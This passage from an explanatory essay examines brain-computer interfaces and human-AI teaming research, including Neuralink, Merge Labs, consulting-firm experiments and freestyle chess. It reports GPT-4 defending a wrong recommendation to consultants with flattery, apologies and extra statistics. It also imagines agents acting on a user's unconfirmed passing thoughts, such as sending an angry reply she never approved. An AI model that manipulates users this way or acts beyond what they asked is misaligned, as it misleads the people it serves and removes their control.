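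OpenAI also invested in Merge Labs and agreed to work with it on AI models for scientific research. OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) argues that technology becomes more powerful and useful each time people gain a more direct way to express what they want. OpenAI expects brain-computer interfaces to give anyone a natural way to interact with AI, and to need AI that can interpret a person's intentions from limited and noisy signals. These reasons for expecting a useful product are much more modest than Altman's 2017 argument about rival species.

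Altman is on both sides of the investment, since he runs OpenAI and co-founded Merge Labs in what OpenAI calls "a personal capacity". OpenAI did not disclose how much it invested. *OpenAI backs Sam Altman's brain-computer interface startup Merge Labs* (Business Today, 2026) described the deal as part of an increasingly circular web around OpenAI. Before Merge Labs launched, the Financial Times reported a valuation of $850 million for the company, according to *Altman's Merge Labs Joins the High-Stakes Race to Merge Human Minds* (The Debrief).

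Musk has a similar financial interest in both sides of the connection. Neuralink makes the implant, and its engineers have linked it to Grok, an AI made by another of his companies. If people come to believe they must merge with AI to keep their influence, both men's companies could sell them the AI and a way to connect to it. That is a reason to look for support from people with nothing to sell, though it doesn't make the argument false.

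### Is the connection the bottleneck?

Suppose the school governor asks an AI for a full report on the future of her school. She types her 100-word request at 40 words a minute, which takes 2.5 minutes. She then reads the 10,000-word answer at 250 words a minute, which takes 40 minutes. An implant that sent her request instantly would save her 2.5 minutes out of 42.5, or about 6 per cent. At Neuralink's claimed 75 words a minute, it would save her about 70 seconds.

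The result changes if the answers are short. Suppose she is discussing the closure with a chatbot, typing 100 words at a time and reading each 50-word reply in 12 seconds. Typing then takes more than 90 per cent of her typing and reading time. Musk's complaint about slow output is reasonable here, and AI is also most likely to be an integrated partner in this kind of quick exchange. But she could speak instead, which requires only a microphone. Ordinary speech runs at about 150 words a minute, twice the speed Neuralink claims for its implant.

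The editor that finishes her sentences needs even less input from her. If it offers five ways to finish a sentence, she can choose one with a single key, but reading all five and deciding which is true takes much longer.

On 30 October 2026, Musk wrote that the output of brain implants would "vastly exceed" the fastest human speech or typing within a few years. A more basic objection is that people may not be able to make decisions that fast. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) relies on a survey by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who estimated that people work at about 10 bits a second across a wide range of tasks. The estimate counts only choices that affect the outcome, such as which key a typist presses, but not how hard. English letters are fairly predictable from those around them, and by a common estimate each carries about one bit. A very fast typist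 who produces 120 five-letter words a minute types 10 letters a second, which conveys about 10 bits a second.

Jiang distinguishes three quantities that are often all called "bandwidth." An implant may record an enormous amount of brain activity, a decoder may extract less information from it, and the person may mean and confirm still less. More electrodes can improve the recording and make decoding more accurate, which is very valuable to a patient, but they don't necessarily help someone decide what to say next.

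A person solving a Rubik's cube makes a few high-level choices each second, such as which face to turn. Each turn requires many finger adjustments that the solver does not choose individually. Jiang suggests that much of human behaviour works like this, with a slow series of decisions that the body carries out in rich detail. An implant could take over the body's role without making the decisions any faster.

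This objection isn't conclusive because, as Jiang concedes, the existing estimates all come from people acting through their natural bodies. They cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain. Someone who pictures a bouquet of flowers, to use Musk's example, may have more in mind than she could describe in a minute. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether a device could read such a picture and whether it is as detailed as it seems to her.

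The governor's larger problem is the 40 minutes of reading. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom doubted that healthy people would gain much from brain implants. The eye already takes in data very quickly, he argued, and the slow part is making sense of it. An implant that delivered 10,000 words to the governor's brain in a second would still leave her to work out what they implied about the buses. Bostrom also pointed to the risks of brain surgery and thought people could get most of the same benefits from devices outside the body, which are easier to upgrade.

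She could read a 500-word summary in only two minutes, but she would give up some of her influence to the AI, as she did when her software summarized her emails.

Tim Urban, who writes Wait But Why, raised the difference in speed with Musk, who admitted that a faster connection would not solve every problem but called it "directionally correct". This is a fair reason to make the connection faster, but it only weakly supports the third premise, which requires the improvement to be large enough to keep people involved. If an AI thinks a thousand times faster than a person, it can do the equivalent of nearly three hours' thinking while she considers something for ten seconds. Cutting the delay in her message from two seconds to two milliseconds changes this very little.

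### Would a connected AI be on the person's side?

A very fast connection would couple a person and an AI more closely, but it would not determine which of them decides. Musk's comparison with the limbic system illustrates the difficulty. Urban describes someone eating a ninth sweet in a row against the judgement of the more rational part of his brain. The two parts are closely connected, yet they conflict, and the rational part is losing. They also share a body and die together, whereas an AI in a company's data centre would keep running after its user died.

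MIT Media Lab's *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* tries to model what a badly aimed connection might do. Nobody can yet run such an experiment on people, so the researchers used a language model as a stand-in for the human. A second system, the "AI-Symbiont", read the model's internal activity and altered it. Researchers typically make such changes by comparing a model's activity on contrasting examples, finding the direction in which it differs, and pushing the activity along that direction. Pushes that suited the task improved the model's performance, but those that didn't reduced it by a larger amount.

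The researchers conclude that the risks of misaligned stimulation may be much greater than the benefits of helpful stimulation. This is hardly surprising, since a random change to a system that already works fairly well is more likely to harm it than improve it. Because a language model is a poor substitute for a brain, the simulation is more useful as a warning to designers than as an estimate of the danger.

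Torres (2026), in *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*, asks who would get to merge, who would own the computers that digital minds ran on, and what would be left of human beings. Torres is writing mainly about uploaded minds and takes it as obvious that rich technologists would exclude almost everybody else. Musk says anyone who wanted an AI extension could have one. Neither offers much evidence, but Torres's question about ownership also applies to an ordinary headset. If one company runs the AI for a million users and can change it overnight, those users may all feel they are thinking for themselves while their influence passes to the company.

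### Security and mental privacy

Urban feared that criminals could steal thoughts and memories from a connected brain. Worse, a device that can write to the brain might let them change someone's vote without her knowing. A faulty implant would also be much harder to replace than a faulty laptop. Urban answered these fears by arguing that most new technologies do more good than harm and that an industry would grow up to protect brains. Computers already have a large security industry, and people still break into them, so this reply will not reassure everyone. An implant that only reads brain signals, such as Neuralink's Telepathy, does not pose the danger of altered thoughts.

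When Urban asked about privacy, Musk assured him that nobody could read a person's thoughts unless she willed it, just as her mouth does not speak unless she wills it. This is close to the truth for present implants, because they decode attempts to speak or move, which the user has to make deliberately.

This may not stay true as the devices improve. Jiang expects a device that reads much more of the brain to pick up words that users considered and rejected, actions they prepared and then cancelled, and emotions they had told nobody about. Users' privacy now depends partly on where the electrodes are and how crude the signals remain. Jiang proposes that a decoded state should count as something a user has said only if the user recognises, selects and authorises it. But this would protect users only from being misquoted, because a company that had recorded the rejected words could still keep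 them.

Neurotechnology companies may well want to sell their users' data. The Australian Human Rights Commission found that 24 of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies could do so, according to a Russian-language article on Neuralink's speech demonstration. Neuralink was not among the 30, and the finding doesn't show that any of the companies actually sell data.

Because of such dangers, Buterin wanted a security-focused open-source movement, rather than private companies, to lead the work. Outsiders could then inspect the software, and a user might run the decoder on her own computer so that the raw signals never left it. He added that superintelligent AI acting independently of humans would make all these problems worse. That comparison supports merging only if merging prevents such AI from taking over, which advocates of merging have to prove.

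### Who acted?

Kao's group gave its users two AI copilots, one for moving a cursor and one for a robotic arm. The software estimates which target or block the user wants and helps the user reach it. The participant with paralysis used the arm to move blocks to chosen places, which he could not do without the copilot. This raises the question of whether he or the software moved them.

It depends on what would have happened if he had wanted something else. In a simple form of shared control, the arm follows a weighted average of the user's signal and the software's. Suppose he wants the block on the left, and his signal pulls left with a strength of 2. The software wrongly predicts that he wants the block on the right and pulls that way with a strength of 5. If his signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the result is a pull of 0.6 to the left, and the arm goes where he wants. If the two signals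 have equal weight, the result is a pull of 1.5 to the right, and the arm goes towards the wrong block.

So he is steering as long as a change in his intention changes the outcome, even if the software controls every detail of the path. A taxi passenger decides where the car goes without touching the wheel. But when the software guesses correctly, the arm reaches the right block whether or not his signal made a difference. Researchers could test whether it did by replacing his brain signal with random noise and counting how often the arm still reached the right block. They could also ask him to choose an unlikely block and see whether he could overrule the software.

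The patient would also need to notice a mistake in time to stop it. Jiang emphasizes a patient's sense that a movement is his own and that he can correct it. A copilot could strengthen that sense by turning a shaky attempt into a smooth movement, but it could also make him feel in control of something the software was going to do anyway.

### Private thoughts, delegated work

Neuralink's engineers recently built a simple version of thought-controlled delegation. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* reports that the October participant imagines saying "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and a Grok agent carries it out on his computer without further help. The request comes straight from his brain, but the AI is as separate from his thinking as if he had typed the request, because he knows what he asked for and the trigger phrase marks when he asked.

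Bashkansky imagines removing that moment. In a scene set in 2027, she puts on a headband at work and reviews her AI agent's overnight work. The labels on a graph confuse her, and a paragraph annoys her. Every ten seconds, Conduit's model turns her vague reactions into written instructions and automatically sends them to the agent, which gives each task to a helper agent. She then makes coffee and briefly thinks about the next day's lunch with a job candidate. The agent decides that she should have an updated graph to show the candidate and assigns another helper to make it.

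The agents are separate assistants, or delegated agents if they run for long. The decoder is harder to classify because it turns her confusion into an order instead of just transmitting an instruction she already had in mind. It does this using a model of language and of what she is likely to say. She might later be unable to say whether she had wanted a new label or had only been puzzled by the old one. If so, the decoder has helped form her intention, and it is the part of the system closest to an integrated partner.

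If the school governor wore such a headband while reading an angry email from a parent, she might think for a moment of telling him to mind his own business. Typing a reply would give her time to reconsider, but with automatic sending, an agent might write and send it before she finished reading his message. By Jiang's standard she would not have said anything, because she never confirmed the reply, but the parent would naturally assume that she had.

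Conduit could ask its users to approve every instruction, or only those that are hard to undo, such as sending a letter. Bashkansky compares decoding to satellite navigation in a city, where a noisy signal becomes useful when the software also has a map and a route. Context should help the model guess correctly more often. But a navigation system can check its guess against the road, whereas a passing wish may have no correct interpretation until the person decides whether she meant it.

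Automatic sending also doesn't reduce the time it takes to check results. If a thought started a new task every ten seconds, the agents would produce 360 results an hour. Bashkansky's character needs about ten seconds to review each one, so she would have to spend the whole next hour checking them or leave some unread.

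## Whether people do better work when closely coupled to AI

People who want to merge with AI assume that a closer connection would make them more capable. Researchers have studied a more ordinary version of this claim in experiments on people who use AI through a screen. Whether the AI seems to help in these experiments depends partly on what the researchers compare the results with.

### Two standards of comparison

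Suppose a person scores 70 out of 100 on a test, an AI scores 80, and the two together score 77. The AI's help raises the person's score by seven points, but letting the AI take the test alone would give the highest score.

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) use the term "human augmentation" when a person and an AI together do better than the person alone, and "human-AI synergy" only when they do better than either alone. Augmentation is a sensible standard where the law, ethics or safety requires a person to be involved, since the AI can't do the job by itself. In other cases, a claim that people and AI work well together usually implies synergy.

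The arithmetic shows why synergy is hard to achieve. Suppose the test has 100 yes-or-no questions, and the person and the AI are both right on 60 and both wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 30, where the AI is right 20 times and the person 10 times. If she keeps the answers they share and tosses a coin for the rest, she would score 75 on average. A score of 77 means that she chose correctly in 17 of the 30 disagreements. To beat the AI's score of 80, she needs to choose correctly in more than 20, and if she always chose correctly she would score 90. So synergy on such a test depends on how well she can tell when to trust the AI, which is a different skill from answering the questions.

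### A hundred experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported how well people, AI, and the two together performed. They expressed each difference in performance as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores vary).

On average, people working with AI outperformed people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, that would lift an average person above about 74 per cent of people working alone. But the pairs did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by an average of 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Augmentation was therefore common in these experiments, but on average there was no synergy.

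The results varied with the kind of task. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, the pairs fell 0.27 short of the better party. In creation tasks, where people produced something open-ended such as a text or an image, they were 0.19 ahead. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant, but it is less certain that pairs outperform the better party at creation. The confidence interval for creation runs from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true average could be zero or slightly negative.

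The result depended even more on whether the person or the AI was better alone. The pair outperformed the person by 0.46 when the person was better, but fell 0.54 short of the AI when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one team's experiments, which used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 per cent accuracy alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still worse than the AI alone. They classified pictures of birds with 81 per cent accuracy alone and 90 per cent with the AI, which was better than either alone.

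Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust advice about it. This fits the arithmetic of the 30 disagreements. For example, someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for judging whether the AI is right when its answer differs from hers.

The averages provide little evidence about integrated partners, because in more than 95 per cent of the systems the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision, as with a separate assistant. In most of the decision tasks, the AI had already made a complete decision. The results did not differ significantly when the AI explained its answer or showed its confidence. Only three experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Those pairs scored 0.22 higher than the better of the person or the AI alone, but the interval runs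 from −0.42 to 0.87, so the result is compatible with a large gain or a moderate loss.

The method also excluded any task that either people or AI cannot do alone, because it needed a separate score for each. This could matter a good deal for close coupling. If janus's enormous branching stories needed both a person and GPT-3, no experiment on them could have been included.

### The jagged frontier

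*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment run with the Boston Consulting Group on 758 of its consultants. Each consultant first did a task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work with GPT-4, with GPT-4 plus videos and documents on how to use it well, or without AI.

About half the consultants developed an idea for a shoe for a neglected market through 18 small tasks, from dividing up the market to drafting a press release. In the later journal version of *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, graders gave the work an average of 4.38 out of 10 without AI, 5.68 with GPT-4, and 5.86 with GPT-4 and the training materials. The average improvement was 32 per cent, compared with more than 40 per cent in the 2023 draft. Consultants with GPT-4 also completed 12.2 per cent more of the tasks and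 worked about a quarter faster.

The other half had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. The researchers designed this task so that GPT-4 would get it wrong without a lot of guidance. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything necessary, but details in interview notes pointed to a different brand. Without AI, 84.5 per cent of consultants chose correctly. With GPT-4 the figure was 70.6 per cent, and with GPT-4 and the training materials it was 60 per cent. The two groups with GPT-4 also finished sooner, in an average of 31 and 26 minutes, compared with 38 for the group without AI.

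The "jagged frontier" is the boundary between tasks that AI can and can't do well. It is called jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a person may lie on opposite sides. The consultants were highly skilled and doing familiar work, but many did not notice that they had moved on to a task AI can't do well.

Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that using GPT-4 made consultants more likely to recommend the wrong brand. Graders still preferred the written recommendations of consultants who had used it, even among recommendations of the wrong brand.

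This result doesn't fit the pattern in the meta-analysis. People were better than the AI at classifying birds, and they did much better on the brand task than GPT-4 was expected to, yet using GPT-4 lowered their scores on that task. The form of the advice may explain this. A program that classifies birds gives a label, which a person can compare with the picture. GPT-4 gave the consultants a fluent argument, and they had to find what it had left out.

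The experiment did not include GPT-4 working alone, so it can't show whether the shoe designers achieved synergy. They may not have, since consultants who copied more of GPT-4's text tended to get better grades for the shoe tasks in the 2023 analysis. If that was because GPT-4's text was better than their own changes to it, GPT-4 might have done about as well without them.

### An AI in place of a colleague

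In a second field experiment, *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4 could supply some of the benefits of a human teammate at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. The journal version covers 791 employees who attended a one-day online workshop in 2024 and worked on real problems from their own business units. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without AI. Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Those with AI also had an hour's training in using it.

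Expert judges, who did not know how anyone had worked, rated the proposals:

| | Average quality, in standard deviations above a person alone | Proposals in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | 0.24 | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | 0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | 0.39 | 15.0% |

One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. This meets a higher bar than ordinary augmentation, but it doesn't show synergy, because again nobody measured what the AI could do alone. Once people had AI, adding a colleague made almost no difference to average quality. Pairs with AI averaged 0.39, compared with 0.24 for pairs without it, but a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four if AI had no effect. Pairs with AI had the most proposals in the top tenth. Their lead was statistically significant over individuals without AI, but not over pairs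 without AI.

AI also changed the kind of ideas people had. Without it, researchers proposed more technical solutions and commercial staff proposed more commercial ones, but this difference disappeared among people who worked alone with AI. Their proposals averaged nearly 900 words, more than twice as long as those of people who worked alone without it. The judges may have rewarded some of that extra detail for its own sake.

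Everyone had to write down five ideas and choose one to develop. Pairs without AI picked the judges' top-rated idea about 50 per cent of the time, compared with about 37 per cent for people with AI and 20 per cent for choosing at random. People with AI still produced better final proposals, because their ideas were better on average. The paper suggests that people may take in ideas less deeply when they develop them with AI, which would make the ideas harder to judge. It also suggests that the AI's approving replies may have raised people's confidence in their first ideas. The second suggestion fits less well with the finding that people with AI were 9.2 percentage points less likely to expect their proposal to reach the top tenth.

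The experiment randomized whether people had AI, but it did not control how they used it. Many participants took more than three-quarters of the sentences in their final text from GPT-4, while others took none and used it only to find or test ideas. The share of copied text is also a poor measure of coupling, because it would be high both for someone who pastes in the first answer and for someone who argues with the AI for two hours and then pastes in the last one.

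### Cyborgs, centaurs and self-automators

Researchers have to look at people's conversations with AI to find out whether the way they work with it matters. *Are you a cyborg, a centaur, or a self-automator?* (Candelon, Kellogg and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of nearly 5,000 interactions between 244 BCG consultants and GPT-4. The consultants had to write a memo to the chief executive recommending one of three fictional brands for investment. Graders scored the memo on whether it named the right brand and how persuasive it was. According to Walsh's *3 ways to use AI*, the software recorded and time-stamped each interaction, and the consultants gave interviews afterwards.

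These are very probably the same people who had GPT-4 for the brand task in the jagged frontier experiment. The employer, the AI and the task match, and the experiment's two GPT-4 groups had 125 and 119 consultants, 244 in total.

The researchers sorted the consultants by asking who decided what needed doing and who decided how to do it. They found three modes:

- **Cyborgs** (60 per cent) decided what to do but let GPT-4 strongly influence how. They used it throughout, broke the problem into steps, gave it new data, pointed out contradictions and asked it to check its results.
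- **Centaurs** (14 per cent) made both decisions themselves and used GPT-4 for selected jobs. One asked how to calculate a market's growth rate between 2013 and 2017, then did the calculation in Excel.
- **Self-automators** (27 per cent) left both decisions to GPT-4. They typically copied all the data into a single prompt and accepted what came back.

The shares add up to 101 per cent because of rounding. *The Three Ways Professionals Work with AI*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, reports that 44 per cent of the self-automators changed nothing in GPT-4's output and the rest made only superficial edits. No consultants let GPT-4 choose what to do while deciding for themselves how to do it.

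Dell'Acqua and colleagues described the first two modes in 2023, borrowing the word "centaur" from chess, where it means a team of a person and a computer. But they looked only at consultants who got the brand task right, so they could not show that either mode led to success.

The cyborgs used GPT-4 as an integrated partner, because they went back and forth with it throughout their reasoning, which made their thinking harder to distinguish from its output. The centaurs and self-automators used it as a separate assistant, though they gave it very different amounts of work.

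Centaurs were the most accurate of the three groups. They did the main analysis themselves and had less contact with GPT-4 than the cyborgs, so accuracy did not simply rise with coupling. Cyborgs and centaurs wrote about equally persuasive memos, and self-automators wrote less persuasive ones.

The earlier experiment makes close coupling look worse. If the consultants are the same, about 159 of the 244, or 65 per cent, chose the right brand. About 34 of them were centaurs. If all the centaurs were right, the cyborgs and self-automators together would have averaged about 60 per cent. If the centaurs were only slightly better than the rest, that average would have been nearly 65. Consultants without AI scored 84.5 per cent. These figures don't separate cyborgs from self-automators or show whether the centaurs did better than the consultants without AI.

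The Digital Data Design Institute recommends centaur mode where mistakes have serious consequences and cyborg mode for persuading people or generating ideas. The results fit the first recommendation but give little support to the second, since centaurs were about as persuasive as cyborgs.

### Asking the model to check itself

Some cyborgs chose the wrong brand even after asking GPT-4 to verify its answer. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a related study of 72 BCG consultants who tried to validate GPT-4's output this way, over 4,339 prompts. When they questioned its recommendation, GPT-4 typically produced more statistics to support it. If they persisted, the replies contained apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. Further questions brought a wider mixture of arguments and appeals to trust.

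This may be partly because the model is continuing a text that already contains its first answer and the reasons for it, so a check within the same conversation is not independent. The centaur who worked out the growth rate in Excel got a result that didn't depend on GPT-4's conclusions about the brands. The researchers similarly advise people to check facts outside the chat, and suggest that companies use separate AI systems to criticize the first one's output.

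GPT-4 was likely to get this task wrong. If its first answer had been right, arguing for it consistently would have kept hesitant consultants from rejecting it without good reason. The study shows that GPT-4 could argue convincingly for a wrong answer, but one task can't show how often defending its answers does more harm than good.

### What the consultants learned

Candelon and colleagues also report that the groups developed different skills. Centaurs deepened their business knowledge by asking about unfamiliar industries and methods. Cyborgs learned how to prompt GPT-4, when to challenge it and how to get more out of it, which the researchers call "newskilling". Candelon and colleagues say that cyborgs kept their business expertise, while Walsh reports that they added little to it. Self-automators developed neither kind of skill.

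These findings are plausible, since people tend to learn what they practise. But consultants with GPT-4 spent about half an hour on the brand task on average, which is too short to gain or lose much expertise. The findings are better evidence of what each mode gives people a chance to learn than of how their abilities would change over a year. To measure that change, researchers would have to test people later without AI.

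### Did the mode cause the result?

The consultants chose how to use GPT-4, so the centaurs may have been more accurate because they were already stronger analysts. Suppose that, however they use AI, 100 strong analysts choose the right brand 90 per cent of the time and 100 weaker ones do so 50 per cent of the time. If 40 of the strong analysts and 10 of the weaker ones work as centaurs, 41 of these 50 people will be right, or 82 per cent. If everyone else works as a cyborg, 99 of those 150 will be right, or 66 per cent. The centaurs will lead by 16 percentage points even though the way people used AI had no effect on their accuracy.

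Strong analysts might well prefer to work as centaurs, because a person has to know which formula she needs before she can ask for it. Catching an error could also lead someone to work as a centaur, rather than result from working that way. A consultant who noticed an error in GPT-4's first reply might decide to do the rest herself, and the researchers would then class her as a centaur.

The training materials are a further complication. Candelon and colleagues write that participants were not given different instructions about how to work with AI. But if these are the same 244 people, 125 of them had seen videos and documents on using GPT-4 effectively, and those 125 did worse on the brand task. The materials may have encouraged some of them to rely on GPT-4 more, or to work with it in a particular mode.

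Researchers could reduce the first problem by comparing consultants who did equally well on the task they completed without AI. Those consultants could still differ in caution, curiosity, or how they felt about AI. Some centaurs said in interviews that they were partly trying to avoid relying too much on it, and such people may also be careful in other ways.

Random assignment would deal with all of these differences. One group might have to consult the AI at every stage, a second could ask it only for facts, methods and edits, and a third could send it a single prompt and receive a finished memo. The software would have to enforce these rules, since people told to delegate may start a conversation anyway. To test augmentation and synergy for each way of working, the experiment would also need a group without AI and a set of memos that the AI wrote alone.

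The choice of AI and of task would still affect the answer. The BCG consultants used GPT-4 as it was at the end of April 2023, although the journal article appeared only in March 2026 (Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work*, 2026). If a newer model can find the right brand from one prompt, self-automators will be as accurate as anyone and will finish first. Centaurs could then introduce mistakes by making their own calculations. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the comparison both on tasks that the current model gets wrong and on tasks that look just as hard but that it gets right, because people at work seldom know in advance which kind they have.

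## Whether close partnership will last

The consultants who worked closely with GPT-4 in 2023 had something to contribute because it was likely to recommend the wrong brand. If an AI reliably recommended the right one, they might only slow it down or introduce mistakes. In 1960 Licklider expected something similar to happen eventually to human-computer partnership in general. He conceded to people with higher hopes for AI that machines working alone would one day be the better thinkers, and wrote about the years before that.

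A study group on future research for the US Air Force estimated that machines alone would not do much thinking of military significance until 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop symbiosis, which left 15 years to use it, though he said the 15 "may be 10 or 500". He expected those years to be intellectually the most creative in human history. His range is too wide to serve as a forecast, but his reasoning implies that the partnership will end when people can no longer add anything the machine lacks.

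### Cyborg periods

*Cyborg Periods* (2023), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues at the ACS research group, replaces Licklider's single interim with separate ones for different fields, such as chess and programming. It divides a field's history into up to three stages. In the human period, people clearly outperform AI, although AI may help a little. In the cyborg period, people and AI have different strengths, so a person with AI outperforms either alone. In the AI period, a person adds nothing or makes the result worse.

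"Cyborg" has a broader meaning here than in Kees and janus's proposal because it covers people who use a separate assistant as well as those who work with an integrated partner. A cyborg period is a time when people who work well with AI can achieve what Vaccaro and colleagues call synergy.

As a test, one commenter on the post proposed asking how best to divide a project's $1,000 budget between people and AI.

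| Stage | Best way to spend $1,000 | Examples given in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human period | All of it on people | Alignment research, high-level decisions in organisations |
| Cyborg period | Some on each, even if the price of either changed tenfold | Visual art, programming, trading |
| AI period | All of it on AI | Chess, Go, shogi |

Unlike a simple comparison of scores, the test accounts for cost. A person might improve the work slightly and still not be worth paying if the same money spent on computing power would improve it more. The commenter suggested tracking how firms in trading, programming and advertising divide their spending between people and computing power, and expected the transitions there to be more gradual than in chess.

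Kulveit and colleagues expect the stages to come at different times in different fields. They thought global supply chains had already been in a cyborg period for decades. Some fields may never reach the AI period, and others may go straight to it from the human period. The order also matters, because people have a better chance of agreeing on limits if AI helps them coordinate before it greatly speeds up AI research. Kulveit and colleagues think even a brief cyborg period could be pivotal, because people are then more powerful than before and can still change what happens next. To use that chance, people would have to recognise which period they are in, but many of the consultants could not tell which side of the jagged frontier they were on.

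A human supervisor can make an AI's decisions worse, even though she is free to accept them all, because she may overrule correct ones. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions and gets one wrong. The supervisor catches that mistake but also wrongly overrules 1 per cent of the correct decisions, so she removes one error and adds about ten. To break even, she could wrongly overrule only one of the 999 correct decisions. So as the AI improves, the supervisor has to become more accurate too, or her corrections will do more harm than good.

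### Freestyle chess

Chess provides an unusually good record of a cyborg period because every game has a result and organisers let people, computers and mixed teams compete under the same rules.

Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, lost a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue in 1997. The next year he played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in a match where both players could consult a chess program while playing. A month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. With them, they drew 3–3. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Ten games are too few to prove this, but it is plausible because both players now had help with tactics.

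In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Hydra, a supercomputer built for chess, was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop. The winners were two American amateurs who used three computers at once. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the computers to look very deeply into positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process could beat a strong computer, or even a strong player with a machine and a worse process.

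The second tournament in the series was less encouraging for people. Nickel reports in *Zor_champ wins Second PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* that a team running Hydra came first out of about 150 participants. The engine Rybka, playing unassisted, came third, just behind its programmer, who had teamed up with it. The organisers planned to lengthen the next tournament's games from 45 minutes a player to 60 so that people could play "a more constructive role".

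The economist Tyler Cowen's *What are humans still good for?* (Marginal Revolution, 2013) listed four ways a player could add to a chess engine's work. She could steer its search away from unpromising moves, or notice where two engines disagreed and have them look harder at that position. She could also decide when further thinking was a waste of time, and prepare a trap for an opponent whose engine's standard openings she knew. Cowen thought that looking for disagreements would remain useful longest. But as engines improved, she would have to look deeper to find a serious disagreement, and would find it harder to judge which engine to trust.

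In *The Freestyle Battle 2014*, tournament director Arno Nickel describes a chess game that shows the value of a second engine. Erdogan Günes had a queen check that would probably have won, but several engines rated the position as level. He believed them, exchanged pieces and reached an equal endgame. While Günes was thinking, his opponent saw another engine, Komodo, analyse the check and realised how strong it was. In later tests on an ordinary computer, Stockfish found the move in three minutes, while Houdini, another leading engine, took 80 minutes to suggest it. A player with enough time to compare several engines might have won, but Günes had only 90 minutes for the whole game, plus 15 seconds a move.

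### When people stopped helping

When people stopped adding anything to chess engines' play depends on the measure and on how long they had to think. In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Kenneth Regan, an expert on computer chess, compared 850 performances in the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008 with 849 by engines playing alone in the same years. He evaluated the moves with a newer engine, Stockfish 4. Freestyle players produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, but they did slightly worse than the engines when he ranked performances by the size of their errors.

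These results are hard to interpret. About half of the engines' performances came from matches that allowed two hours for the first 40 moves, more time than freestyle players had, and those performances dominated the engines' results on errors. Freestyle players also ran engines themselves, so a high rate of agreement with Stockfish may reflect their software as much as their judgement.

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, puts the turning point in chess at around 2007. In this account, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to check for blunders. By the early 2000s, players left most of the play to engines and chose among their suggestions. From about 2007, human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games, and people's main remaining job was to prepare openings. If this is right, players went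 from working with an integrated partner during the game to setting up a largely separate system beforehand.

In 2013, Cowen reported a later date. The best mixed teams had been stronger than chess engines in 90-minute games in about 2008, but some players thought that people no longer added anything at that speed. The same players thought that people still helped when they had around a day for each move.

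The 2014 tournament tested the 90-minute claim. After 18 of its 29 rounds, mixed teams had won 24 games against engines playing alone, lost 13 and drawn 59, which gave them 53.5 points to the engines' 42.5. If wins and losses were equally likely, a split this uneven would happen about one time in ten. The teams also played White, which has the advantage of moving first, in 54 of the 96 games. They scored 65 per cent with White and 44 per cent with Black, so if they had played each colour equally often, they would have scored about 54 per cent instead of 56. An engine running on unusually powerful hardware scored even against them over 30 games.

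People therefore probably still helped a little in 2014, later than Gwern's account suggests, though a better computer might have helped as much. There is little evidence after that. Ozymandias (2019), a freestyle player writing on a forum for the game, counts eight tournaments with $132,000 in prizes between 2005 and 2008, but only three notable sponsored ones in the following decade. In the last, in 2017, an engine finished first and the best mixed team third.

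In correspondence chess, players can take days over a move and are allowed to use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), Jon Edwards writes that strong events now regularly end without a single win. Edwards himself recently won the world title with only two more wins than losses, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses.

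Only a few years earlier, Edwards could still win by finding what engines missed. In one game, the engines favoured a line that won a pawn but led to a drawn endgame. He found a rook move that led to a winning endgame too far ahead for them to calculate. But in the championship, one of his long-term plans required more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50. He tried something else, and the game still ended in a draw.

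So many draws also make it hard to tell whether a person is contributing. If perfect play leads to a draw, two nearly perfect teams will draw whoever is on them. In November 2025, readers commenting on ChessBase's *Not all draws are the same* discussed a scoring system that would split the points 3–1 in some drawn games if one side finished with more material. This might reveal smaller differences between teams, but those could still come from their computers.

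In *Garry Kasparov’s Deep Thinking*, Collins quotes Kasparov describing the whole period in which people and machines could compete at chess as "a tiny dot on the historical timeline". The period in which mixed teams had a clear advantage was not much longer.

### Why chess may mislead

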